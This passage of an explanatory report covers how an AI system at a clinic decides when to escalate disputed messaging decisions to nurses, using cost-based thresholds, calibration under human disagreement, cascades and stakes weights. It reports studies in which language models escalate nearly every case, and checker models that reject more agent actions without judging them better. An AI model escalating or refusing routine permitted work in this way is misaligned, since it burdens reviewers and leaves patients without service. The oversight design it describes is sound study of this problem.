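Clearer rules may also take less writing than Berlin and Swanda's 300 lines suggest. For 37,286 decisions from AskReddit, the auditor judged the same posts against three versions of the same rules. Adding short descriptions to the headings reduced ambiguity from 18.2% to 8.8%, and using the full text reduced it only slightly more, to 7.4%. All these figures depend on the auditor, which is a language model. Its stability scores for individual decisions had a correlation of 0.66 with 121 people's ratings of 30 cases.

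### A biased model, or one out of its depth

If a patient writes "doubled up on my oxys" to a model that has seen little drug slang, the model's score carries little information, but a single measure of uncertainty may not show why. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) demonstrates this problem in facial expression recognition. Faces that people label differently and images unlike the training data both produce high uncertainty, so one threshold cannot tell them apart. Separate scores for ambiguity and unfamiliarity could. The clinic could then respond differently to each, since restating slang in plain words may fix an unfamiliar message but rewording won't resolve a moral ambiguity.

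Reviewers also want to see different things in the two situations. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) reports a survey of clinicians about AI systems that prescribe drugs. When a case was ambiguous, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15.3% wanted the system to abstain. When the model lacked knowledge, 46.9% wanted it to abstain and 36.9% wanted the summary. A nurse should probably see the reason for each referral, and perhaps no moral score when the model lacks knowledge.

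Bias is harder to catch because a biased model can be confident. One test is to change a detail that should make no difference, such as the patient's address, and run the model again. If the score for the dangerous-dose message falls from 0.95 to 0.40, the address is affecting the verdict. A nurse can decide that case, but the bias will still affect later patients, including in cases no one reviews because the two modules agree. Nurses may have the same bias.

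### Exceptions that nobody wrote down

A rule against vehicles in a park would keep out an ambulance and let in a drone. *Accounting for Context* (2026) argues that a system should lower its confidence in the rule in cases like the ambulance's. How much depends partly on which exceptions people accept, which one study measured for a simple everyday rule.

In *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) recruited 407 people online and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined one setting (a deli, a single bathroom or airport security) and judged whether various people could cut in line. The study used 25 scenarios in all. Participants also rated how cutting would affect the others in line and the person cutting, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same.

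People accepted some exceptions to the rule against cutting in line far more than others. About 88% would let a diabetic customer who urgently needed sugar go first, and about 56% accepted someone who wanted a refill of tap water. Only about 31% accepted a customer who was extremely hungry after a 24-hour fast for a medical procedure. A patched rule such as "you may cut if you don't want the main service" doesn't fit these answers. Most people accepted the diabetic customer, who wants to buy something like everyone else in line, and most refused a customer who only had questions about a catering order.

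The verdict was most closely related to the rating of what would happen if everyone did the same. Benefit to the person cutting had no clear effect. A clinic considering an exception could likewise ask what would happen if the assistant told the caregiver in every case like this one.

The team then built a model of these judgments called a SEP-net (scenario, evaluation, preference). It extends a CP-net, an existing way to represent preferences that depend on circumstances. The location and the reason for cutting form the first layer, the ratings form the second, and the verdict is the third. In the simpler of two versions, the model sorts each rating into one of four bands and looks up the verdict most people in that band gave for the same location and reason. It then takes the majority verdict across the ratings, using the location to break ties. The location can also affect the verdict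 directly, which represents people who apply a rule without weighing consequences.

This version of the SEP-net predicted 78.7% of individual judgments correctly. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, was equally accurate but slower to train. A random forest reached 76.5% and a support vector machine 71.2%. The team left the competing methods at their default settings. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2025), a summary for the 2025 AAMAS conference, describes the SEP-net as outperforming standard methods, although it only tied with XGBoost on accuracy.

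For an unforeseen exception, the more serious limit is that the model uses a person's own ratings of the case and learns from earlier answers about the same reason for cutting. A clinic has neither when a new kind of exception first appears. Awad and colleagues warn that sensitive uses such as health care would need careful modelling. So a person needs to review the first case of a new kind, and the clinic can consider amending its rule afterwards. For the dangerous dose, an amendment could only speed up the referral, because HIPAA's exception still depends on a professional's judgment.

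The first case also has to show up as a disagreement. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, 90.6% of people refused a delivery 15 miles outside the permitted radius, but only about 40% refused one that was 0.01 miles outside. The distance made almost no difference to off-the-shelf language models, and prompting them to reason as consequentialists or virtue ethicists hardly helped. A clinic that uses such a model could try leaving the consent policy out of its prompt, so that the model judges the message itself rather than whether it complies with the policy.

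### Conflicts between constraints, and third options

Sometimes no available action satisfies every constraint. *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2026) classifies such conflicts for AI agents, focusing on ones that nobody anticipated before deployment.

| Category | What causes the conflict | Example from the clinic |
|---|---|---|
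| Unsatisfiability | The constraints contradict each other, or rest on values with no common unit | One policy requires a reply to every caregiver and another forbids any reply |
| Mutual exclusivity | The constraints are compatible, but time or space is short, or satisfying one rules out another | The clinic could get consent and warn the caregiver, but not quickly enough |
| Uncertainty | The agent lacks knowledge, or chance affects the outcome | Nobody knows how many tablets the patient took |

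In the proposed five-step process, the agent first recognises that the conflict is new, before acting on its existing policy. It then identifies the type of conflict, looks for further information that may be relevant, proposes several courses of action and chooses one, and carries it out while monitoring whether the conflict is over. Designers can often remove outright contradictions in advance, so Jones, Wray and Laird concentrate on the other two categories.

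They illustrate the process with a scenario in which an autonomous naval vessel has to stop a pirate attack and also inspect an unidentified drifting object. The vessel sends a small aerial drone to mark the object with a beacon, so that it can deal with the pirates first and inspect the object later. The clinic's assistant could look for a similar third option. It could send the patient emergency instructions and ask permission to tell the caregiver, which would give neither module a reason to reject the plan. The nurse is still needed if the patient has stopped answering.

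In another scenario, pirates attack four merchant ships at once and the vessel can reach only one. As with a patient's two conflicting requests about telling the family, ranking the rules doesn't help. In a third scenario, a policy that weighed rescuing a lost sailor against returning to port sometimes turned back after the vessel had spotted the sailor. Another policy, which never abandoned a sailor once spotted, performed almost as well overall and was consistent with the common view that spotting a sailor creates a duty to rescue them. Some duties may therefore work better as hard constraints than as weights.

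Jones and colleagues ran simulations but did not study what people would decide, and none of the five steps involves consulting a person. Their work helps a designer identify a conflict and look for alternatives, but it gives no evidence on when an agent should trust its own solution.

### Whether contested cases belong with people

Suppose the patient took the double dose, is only slightly drowsy, and wrote last month, "Never tell my family about my medication." Two good nurses could disagree about whether to call the caregiver, even though the facts and the rule are both clear.

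Such disagreement is common. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged 100 everyday dilemmas with the consequences written out. Any two of them chose the same action in only 65% to 69% of cases, but they agreed on what was best for the person described in the dilemma in 94% to 98% of cases.

Models do not reliably identify the cases people disagree about. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared eight image classifiers with groups of human labelers and found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.55 between a model's uncertainty and human disagreement. The classifiers gave confident answers on some images that divided people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that language models matched human choices between patients when nearly everyone agreed, but chose differently when people were divided. To learn which types of message people disagree about, the clinic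 would have to ask several nurses about the same past cases.

The usual reason for handing a case to a person is that the person will handle it better, which may not be true of contested cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes systems that learn to defer only the cases an expert is likely to handle better than the model, which aren't always the most uncertain ones. Without agreed right answers, there is nothing to train such a system on. And if two nurses agree on 66% of contested messages, the outcome for the other 34% depends on which nurse is on duty.

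A panel helps less than one might expect. Two panels of three nurses, each deciding by majority of independent votes, would agree on at most about 79% of the messages they both reviewed, and would take three times the work. If all the disagreement came from cases that split nurses evenly, the panels would still agree on only 66%.

The better argument for a reviewer is that a person has the authority to decide. A nurse has a professional duty to the patient, can explain the decision, and can face a complaint about it. The moral model's verdict may be just as arbitrary as the nurse's, and nobody is accountable for it. This argument is strongest when a contested case is rare or the harm is irreversible, as with a possible overdose. It is weaker for a routine question that comes up 20 times a day, where patients have a reasonable claim to equal treatment.

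People with authority could decide once how the clinic will treat each type of routine question, and software could apply the decision. Berlin and Swanda divide the work similarly. But O'Herlihy and Català note that Reddit deliberately keeps its rules general, because very specific rules can create loopholes and leave moderators less room to handle new situations. A clinic could set a policy for common cases and still let staff or patients ask for a review.

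The clinic could also ask its nurses whether a call would help this patient, rather than whether calling is right. The annotators nearly agreed on what was best for the person, so nurses might agree more on this narrower question. The clinic would still have to decide how much the patient's written refusal should count against that help, and it could do so before the next such message arrives.

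## Setting the confidence threshold

A clinic that has set policies for its common cases will still have some disagreements to resolve. The simplest trigger for review sends such a case to a nurse if the probability that the default action is right is below a fixed number.

### A threshold from two costs

Let $c$ be the cost of one review, $L$ the cost of one error, and $p$ the probability that the default action is right. A review costs $c$ whatever the nurse decides. Acting without a review costs nothing if the action is right and $L$ if it is wrong, so its expected cost is $(1-p)L$. The review is worth its cost when

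$$c < (1-p)L, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

If an error is as bad as four reviews, $c/L$ is 0.25 and the threshold is 75%. At $p = 0.70$, acting without a review has an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 reviews, so it's better to ask the nurse. At $p = 0.80$, the expected loss is 0.8 reviews, so it's better to act.

| Cost of one error, in reviews | Escalate when the default action is less likely to be right than |
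|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 100 | 99% |

C. K. Chow described this rule for pattern recognition in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). *Removable Defects* (2026) applies it to AI systems that escalate cases and calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". A clinic should therefore be able to change the threshold when its costs change, without rebuilding anything.

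The formula assumes that every error does equal harm, which is false for a clinic that sends both appointment reminders and overdose warnings. It also assumes that the reviewer is always right. If nurses get a share $e$ of their reviews wrong, the expected loss from a review is $c + eL$ and the threshold drops to $1 - c/L - e$. With $e$ at 10%, a 75% threshold drops to 65%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold for AI agents and avoid the problem of reviewer error by defining the right answer as whatever the human prefers. The definition of a missed conflict avoids it in the same way.

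### Which module's confidence to use

The formula uses the probability that the default action is right. A module's confidence is the probability that its own verdict is right, so the two are the same only for the module whose verdict becomes the default action.

In the clinic the rule takes precedence, so the default is to withhold the dangerous-dose message. The moral model approves the message with a score of 0.95. A trigger that escalated whenever the model's confidence was below 75% would skip this case, and the caregiver would not get the message. But the model's high confidence is evidence against withholding. If 0.95 were a true probability, withholding would have only a 5% chance of being right, and the nurse should get the case at once.

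Taking the score literally is also a problem, because it would send every disagreement to a nurse, all 326 a day in the earlier example. A model that disagrees with the rule gives the default action less than a 50% chance of being right, which is below every threshold in the table. But the example also assumed that nurses override the default in only one disagreement out of twenty. The default would then be right in 95% of disagreements, so the model's scores would predict the nurses' decisions very poorly. An average review would be worthwhile only if preventing an error were worth more than 20 reviews.

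The rule checker's confidence doesn't help much either. It can correctly report with 99% confidence that the consent rule forbids the message, and the nurse may still pick up the phone because the rule lacks an exception.

The clinic therefore needs a third number, an estimate of the chance that a nurse would keep the default action. This estimate can use both modules' outputs, but the clinic has to train it on past reviews. *Removable Defects* supports a separate estimate with a 2016 theoretical result by Cortes and colleagues. They showed that when a model is restricted in what it can represent, the best rule for escalation is not a threshold on that model's own confidence.

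### What overconfidence and underconfidence cost

Suppose the clinic's estimate runs 10 points too high. A default action with a 65% chance of being right is then estimated at 75%, so a 75% threshold is effectively a 65% threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove the general case, that a constant bias of $\mu$ moves the effective threshold from $\tau$ to $\tau - \mu$, and that the expected loss rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

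Suppose one error counts as much as four reviews, and on a given day 40 disagreements have a true probability between 65% and 75%, averaging 70%. The overconfident system acts on all 40, which saves 40 reviews but misses 12 conflicts, equivalent to 48 reviews. Now suppose the estimate runs 10 points too low, and another 40 cases lie between 75% and 85%, averaging 80%. The nurses do 40 extra reviews and catch 8 errors, equivalent to 32 reviews. The net loss is equivalent to eight reviews in both cases, but the clinic will see the extra reviews in its queue and won't see the missed conflicts there.

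A wrong probability matters only if it moves a case across the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an 80% threshold, where it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. The clinic should check calibration around its threshold first, since calibration can be good on average but poor there.

The bias may also differ between verdicts. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. For the clinic, this could mean one threshold when the default is to withhold a message and another when the default is to send it.

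### Letting a language model decide when to escalate

A clinic might instead ask the language model whether to act or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families this way. The main tasks were to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowdworkers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. After each prediction, the model chose whether to implement it or escalate.

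A model may escalate a case because its confidence in its prediction is low or because its threshold for acting without review is high. To separate these causes, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju supplied a statistic with each case, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

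These thresholds ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if the statistic indicated perfect accuracy. GPT-5-nano, from the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%. Neither size nor architecture predicted the threshold. A clinic that replaced one model with another from the same family could see its review volume jump even with the same prompt.

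DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next removed the statistic and used each model's escalation rate to infer the model's estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's inferred accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but was as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments.

The researchers also tried to move two of the models toward the 75% threshold by telling them that an error is four times as bad as an escalation.

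| Condition | Right decisions, Qwen3.5-9B | Right decisions, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the relative cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on answers that took the accuracy from the statistic, calculated the expected loss from acting and compared it with the loss from escalating. The model then made nearly every decision correctly, including on the film task, which was not in its training data. When they removed the statistic, the model made up an accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%. On the two tasks they checked, it got about 84% of decisions right overall, but only 48% to 68% when an error counted as much as four escalations.

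So the model learned to do the arithmetic, which a line of ordinary code can do. The clinic lacks a trustworthy probability to use in that calculation, and this kind of fine-tuning doesn't provide one.

In the moral dilemmas in the study's appendix, six of the models predicted which group a survey respondent would want a self-driving car to save. They escalated 68% to 98% of these cases with the statistic and 71% to 100% without it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju interpret this as appropriate uncertainty. That seems fair, because even with the statistic the models predicted only 61% to 70% of the answers correctly, below the 75% threshold. But the statistic made little difference to how often they escalated, and three of the six also escalated readily on the ordinary tasks, where their implicit thresholds were above 90%. When nearly every dilemma is escalated, a nurse also can't use the escalations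 to decide which one to review first.

### Training a second model to predict errors

Content moderation has a worked example of the separate estimate the clinic needs. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models label content and trained a second, much simpler model to predict whether each label was right.

The second model takes three kinds of input from the language model. The first comes from the probabilities behind the language model's answer, such as the gap between the two most likely labels. The second is the confidence it outputs when prompted. The third is whether it gave one of two special answers instead of yes or no, one for missing evidence and one for a case the policy doesn't cover. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and using those the policy doesn't cover to prompt a policy update.

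Tests of the method used 1,680 English texts, many with several labels to check, and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The second model trained on about 3,500 labelled examples for text and about 800 for video.

To set the threshold, Bachar and colleagues based the cost of a review on the reviewer's time and the cost of an error on the business it would lose. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, for which Chow's rule gives a threshold of 36%. They instead tried a range of thresholds on held-out cases and kept the one with the lowest total cost, which was consistently near 50%. However, their cost formula credits each caught error twice, once as an avoided loss and once by leaving it out of the missed errors. This has the same effect as doubling the cost of an error, which would raise the ideal threshold from 36% to 68%. Their dollar savings are therefore less reliable than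 their counts of reviews.

With GPT-4o-mini on the text data, the best single signal, the gap between the two most likely labels, sent 331 of about 900 test cases to review. The second model sent 148. The test set contained 150 errors, and the published accuracy scores imply that the single signal missed about 33 of them and the second model about 45. The table gives the total cost, recalculated with each error counted once. The last column uses the same decisions but weights each error as heavily as four reviews.

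| Policy | Reviews | Errors missed | Total cost in errors, at 0.64 per review | Total cost in errors, at 0.25 per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Single signal | 331 | 33 | 245 | 116 |
| Second model | 148 | 45 | 140 | 82 |

The second model cuts reviews by more than half but misses about 12 more errors. At the study's prices, it is only slightly cheaper than reviewing nothing, because a review costs nearly two-thirds as much as an error. It looks much better when errors are expensive, as they would be in a clinic.

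The results for video were weaker. Reviews fell from 107 to 80 with GPT-4o-mini, and two open models gained nothing over the single signal. Bachar and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning raised the language model's confidence without improving its calibration. Extra reasoning did help the models in the previous study, but their task was to use a probability they were given, not to produce a good one.

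A clinic could train the same kind of predictor on the moral model's score, the rule checker's uncertainty about whether the rule applies, whether a verdict is missing, and the type of message. Each label would record whether the nurse changed the default action. Reviewing all 326 daily disagreements for eleven days would yield about 3,500 labels and take nurses roughly 175 hours. If nurses override one default in twenty, fewer than 200 of those labels would be overrides.

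### Choosing the threshold from labelled cases

We can also set the threshold directly from labelled cases, without trusting the probabilities. The confidence score then only has to rank cases reasonably well, with the doubtful ones lower. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this for language models that judge which of two texts is better, and proves a guarantee.

1. Collect cases with human verdicts. Their main experiments used 500.
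2. Choose a target, such as at most 10% wrong among the verdicts the system accepts, and a tolerated chance of missing that target, such as 10%.
3. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999. Count the accepted cases, $n$, and the wrong verdicts among them, $k$.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. If it is within the target, loosen the threshold a little and repeat.
5. Stop when the bound exceeds the target, and keep the last threshold that passed.

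The upper bound is the highest error rate that could still plausibly have produced so few errors:

$$R^{+} = \sup\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Bin}(n,R)$ is the number of errors in $n$ cases when each is wrong with probability $R$, and $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of missing the target. If the system accepts 100 cases and 5 are wrong, the bound at $\delta = 0.1$ is about 9% and the threshold passes. If 7 are wrong, the bound is about 11.5%, and the threshold fails even though the observed rate is only 7%.

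Jung and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of their data and counted how often the accepted verdicts met the target for agreement with people.

| How the threshold was set | Target met, summaries (90% agreement) | Target met, chatbot answers (85% agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the target, trusting GPT-4's confidence | 42.0% | 0.1% |
| From GPT-4's observed error rate | 47.5% | 54.4% |
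| From the upper bound, with three models | 90.8% | 91.0% |

A threshold chosen from the observed rate misses its target about half the time, because the method picks the loosest threshold that passes, and a threshold can pass by luck.

The three models form a cascade, in which each model passes the cases it is unsure about to a stronger, more expensive one. If the strongest model is also unsure, the system gives no verdict, and no person reviews the case. This happened for about 44% of the summaries and 37% of the chatbot answers. Those shares are the study's closest equivalent to the share of cases that would go to human review.

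Better confidence scores reduce that share. Jung and colleagues prompted each model up to five times, each time with sample judgments from a different annotator, and averaged the answers. With GPT-4 on one dataset, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 22 points to under 10. A clinic could try the same with sample decisions from five nurses.

The guarantee holds when new cases resemble the labelled ones, though it also held in a test where the two sets came from different chatbots. It applies to accepted verdicts as a group, so the clinic could meet a 90% target while getting every overdose message wrong, if those messages were rare enough.

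Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, show that the share of cases a threshold escalates can vary widely with the kind of case. They paired JEV, a cheap judge that returns only a verdict and probabilities, with GPT-6, so this cascade also escalates to a stronger model. They chose a confidence threshold of 0.9 using 96 pairs of answers, then applied it unchanged to 1,610 new pairs. JEV escalated 31% of the new pairs, including 85% of those it had judged wrongly, and the cascade was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone. The same threshold escalated 25% of pairs on a benchmark of ordinary preferences and 65% on a benchmark of difficult reasoning.

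Li and colleagues then ran a live test on 570 pairs from two harder workloads, with a new threshold for each. On these pairs, JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it escalated 74% of the pairs. A clinic that tuned its threshold on appointment reminders could have a similar problem when it starts messaging relatives.

The new thresholds came from a cautious rule. For each labelled pair, Li and colleagues recorded whether the cascade did better than GPT-6 alone (1), worse (−1) or the same (0). The simple rule takes the loosest threshold whose average is no worse than −0.02, a loss of two points. The cautious rule requires the same of a lower confidence bound,

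$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \ge -0.02,$$

where $\bar d$ is the average, $s$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of labelled pairs. In simulations with about 100 labels, the simple rule chose a threshold that lost more than two points about 45% of the time, and the cautious rule about 5%. Choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark reduced the risk to under 1%. The simulations drew their labels and test cases from the same pool, so real workloads may be less forgiving.

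The cautious rule needs a change before a clinic can use it. GPT-6 makes mistakes that JEV can correct, so some pairs score 1. But a nurse's decision counts as right by definition, so the automatic decision can only match it or be wrong. With 100 labelled cases, a single error gives a lower bound of −0.026, and the threshold fails. With no errors, the standard deviation is zero and the threshold passes, even though 100 cases can't prove that errors never happen. The exact bound that Jung and colleagues use handles this better. To show with 95% confidence that nurses would override fewer than 2% of the accepted decisions, the clinic would need 149 accepted cases with no overrides.

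A threshold helps only if confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. When Li and colleagues had JEV and two GPT models judge general answers without a reference text, all three performed near chance, with an average confidence above 90%. Moral verdicts have no reference text either, so the clinic should test whether confidence tracks correctness before it fits any threshold.

### When confidence only predicts majority opinion

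Jung and colleagues guarantee agreement with the majority when they have several human verdicts for a case. Developers often train moral models on majority verdicts too, so a model may be very confident in the majority verdict even when people were divided.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) explains how the usual calibration tests encourage models to hide human disagreement. When people split 60 to 40, a model that predicts human votes perfectly reports 60% confidence. Its verdict always matches the majority, so its measured accuracy is 100% and it counts as badly underconfident. To pass, it would have to report nearly 100% even though people were split.

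*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect when developers correct a model's confidence after training. In a simulation, annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of cases. A standard correction, fitted to majority votes, reduced the calibration error measured against the majority from 3.25% to 1.11%, but increased the error measured against individual annotators from 6.26% to 9.64%.

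Whether confidence is calibrated to individual nurses or to the majority affects how many conflicts the system misses, because a single nurse reviews each case. If 70% of nurses would leave a default action in place, the reviewing nurse has a 70% chance of doing so, and a system calibrated to individual nurses with a 75% threshold would escalate the case. A system calibrated to the majority might report 98% confidence and act without escalating.

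*Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that the share of judges who agree is not the probability that they are correct. If each of 101 judges were independently right 60% of the time, their majority would be right about 98% of the time, so a 60% vote would understate how likely the majority is to be right. A 95% vote can overstate it if the judges share a bias, as Delphi's mostly American crowdworkers did about eating with the left hand. For the clinic's trigger, the votes that matter are those its own nurses would cast.

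Evidence suggests that language models' verdicts on moral cases can fail to reflect divided opinion. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They asked ten models about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it. The models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed. On the most evenly split dilemmas, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. Even the best models often gave the same verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable". If the clinic's model did this, it could be as confident in approving a forbidden message that divides the nurses as in approving the dangerous-dose message.

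Good agreement on labels doesn't rule this out. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that three leading models matched the majority's moral verdict in about 88% of cases, but their verdicts rested on a different mix of moral grounds than people's did. A model that usually reaches the same verdict as people for different reasons may disagree with them when those reasons support different verdicts.

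However, *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) asked models about court opinions and found that they were less certain on the questions where human annotators agreed less. Those questions were about legal reasoning rather than what to do, and the models could express doubt explicitly by answering "unknown" or "hard to say". The clinic could easily offer its moral model the same option and check whether the model uses it on the messages that divide the nurses.

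Calibrating to individual nurses may take less data than it seems. Tao and colleagues found that one randomly drawn annotation per case worked as well as the full spread of votes. They tested this on everyday images, sentence pairs, and skin lesions with simulated diagnoses, not on moral judgments. If the result carries over, the clinic could use its ordinary review log instead of having a panel judge every message, provided it assigns cases to nurses at random. If one nurse handled all the opioid messages, the log would contain only that nurse's decisions on them.

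## Weighting by what is at stake

If every error carries the same penalty, a misdirected appointment reminder counts as much as a missed overdose. A stakes weight sets the penalty for each case separately, so the threshold is stricter where an error could do more harm.

### A threshold that rises with the stakes

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, applies the threshold for fallible reviewers to errors of different gravity. Let $L$ now be the cost of an error in the case at hand and $r$ the chance that an error remains after the review, with $c$ and $p$ as before. A review is the cheaper option when

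$$p < 1 - r - \frac{c}{L}.$$

With $c = 1$ and $r = 0.05$, the threshold is 75% for a reminder ($L = 5$) and 94% for an overdose ($L = 100$). If the default action is 90% likely to be right in both cases, the system acts on the reminder itself and sends the overdose case to the nurse for review.

When the right-hand side is zero or less, no probability can fall below it, so a review is never worthwhile. This happens when an error is hardly worse than the review itself or when reviewers are very unreliable. With $r = 0.05$, a review is never worthwhile once $L$ is about 1.05 or lower. At $L = 5$, a reviewer who leaves errors in 80% of cases is not worth consulting.

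The threshold also cannot exceed $1 - r$, here 95%, so raising $L$ from 100 to a million moves it by less than one point. If the default action is 96% likely to be right, a nurse who gets 5% of reviews wrong will make things worse on average, however high the stakes. Cutting $r$ to 0.01 would raise the threshold at $L = 100$ to 98%. For the most serious messages, the clinic therefore gains more from careful review, such as adding a second nurse, than from a bigger weight.

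Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, simulated the effect of reviewer error. Their classifier estimates from weather and river-flow data whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon on a given day. Review improves overall accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the classifier on the days sent to review, which here meant more than 93.05% of the time. The classifier alone was right on 92.7% of all days. Reviewers with 90% accuracy lowered overall accuracy to 91.3%, and reviewers with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%.

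A clinic could estimate $r$ by having a second nurse decide a sample of reviewed cases again. This estimate will be too high for contested messages because it will count honest disagreement as error.

### Separate thresholds for withholding and sending

In the river study, a missed warm day counts as much as 100 reviews and a false alarm as much as 3. With a perfect reviewer, the system should therefore escalate a day predicted to be cool when the chance of error exceeds 0.01, and a day predicted to be warm when it exceeds 0.333. This means it needs separate confidence thresholds, 99% for cool predictions and 67% for warm ones.

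For the clinic, the message determines which direction of error is worse. The weights below are illustrative, and the thresholds again assume $c = 1$ and $r = 0.05$.

| Message | Cost of wrongly withholding | Threshold if the default is to withhold | Cost of wrongly sending | Threshold if the default is to send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose warning to a caregiver | 100 | 94% | 10 | 85% |
| Appointment reminder to a relative | 5 | 75% | 20 | 90% |

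Withholding a reminder may cost the patient an appointment, but sending it could tell a relative that the patient is seeing a psychiatrist.

Weighting errors unequally can also change which default is better. With these weights, sending the overdose warning has a lower expected loss than withholding it once the chance that sending is right exceeds 10/110, or about 9%. The river study suggests how much a better default can reduce losses. By its published percentages, the classifier alone produced a loss equivalent to about 2.6 reviews a day. Moving its cut-off to reflect how serious each type of error was reduced that to 0.596 without any human review, and the best policy with human review reduced it to 0.416. The clinic can't switch the default for overdoses, because HIPAA's exception requires a professional's judgment, but it could for reminders.

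### High stakes require estimates of small risks

Yu and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the chance that the classifier was wrong. One applied Chow's rule to the classifier's own confidence, and the other used a second model with six kinds of input, including disagreement between classifiers and distance from the training data. The second model was slightly better at ranking errors above correct predictions (0.889 against 0.869, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But its daily loss was equivalent to 0.567 reviews, against 0.416 for Chow's rule, and it sent 44% of days to review, against 31% for Chow's rule.

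The likely reason is that the threshold for a predicted cool day was a 1% risk, and the second model had learned from 1,195 days with only about 98 errors. That is very little data for distinguishing a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk. The clinic would have the same trouble with overdoses, which have the highest weight and the fewest past cases.

Chow's rule depends on calibration, however. On a deliberately overconfident classifier, its loss was 1.478 reviews a day, compared with 0.566 for the second model. The second model beat Chow's rule on six of 12 ordinary classifiers, and so did a much simpler correction that recalibrated confidence separately for each predicted label. The average difference in loss between the two corrections was too small to distinguish from zero. A clinic with an overconfident estimate should probably recalibrate it separately for "send" and "withhold" before building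 anything more complex.

The study also tested the classifier at ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. A safeguard that flags inputs unlike the training data sent every day at every station to review. This policy had the lowest total loss at eight stations, but only if reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time. Chow's rule sent 8% to 36% of days to review and never had the lowest loss. When the team fixed the share of days to review, no policy was consistently best. A clinic that opens a new branch could likewise review every case for a while and use the results to set local thresholds.

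### How the rarity of errors enters

Designers often compare checkers by two rates: the share of bad actions a checker catches and the share of good actions it wrongly rejects. These rates don't show how many good actions there are for each bad one. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, a study of language models that check an AI agent's planned actions before it carries them out, combine the rates as

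$$U = \text{catch rate} - w \times \text{false rejection rate}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi)\,c_{\text{FR}}}{\pi\, c_{\text{miss}}}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of actions that are bad, $c_{\text{FR}}$ is the loss from a false rejection, and $c_{\text{miss}}$ is the loss from a missed error. Suppose a missed error is 100 times as bad as a false rejection. A lenient checker catches 90% of bad messages and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, and a strict checker catches 95% and wrongly rejects 20%.

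| Share of messages that are bad | $w$ | $U$, lenient checker | $U$, strict checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.1% | 9.99 | −0.10 | −1.05 |

The strict checker is better only when bad messages are common. When one message in a thousand is bad, both checkers do worse than letting everything through, even though a miss counts 100 times as much as a false rejection.

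Han and colleagues found that when a model read more of a plan at once, it rejected more actions, both good and bad, but got no better at telling them apart. A checker may therefore catch more bad actions simply because it has become stricter.

The clinic should not lower $L$ just because an error is rare. A well-calibrated $p$ already reflects how rarely the default action is wrong, so lowering $L$ as well would count that rarity twice.

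### Assigning a stakes weight

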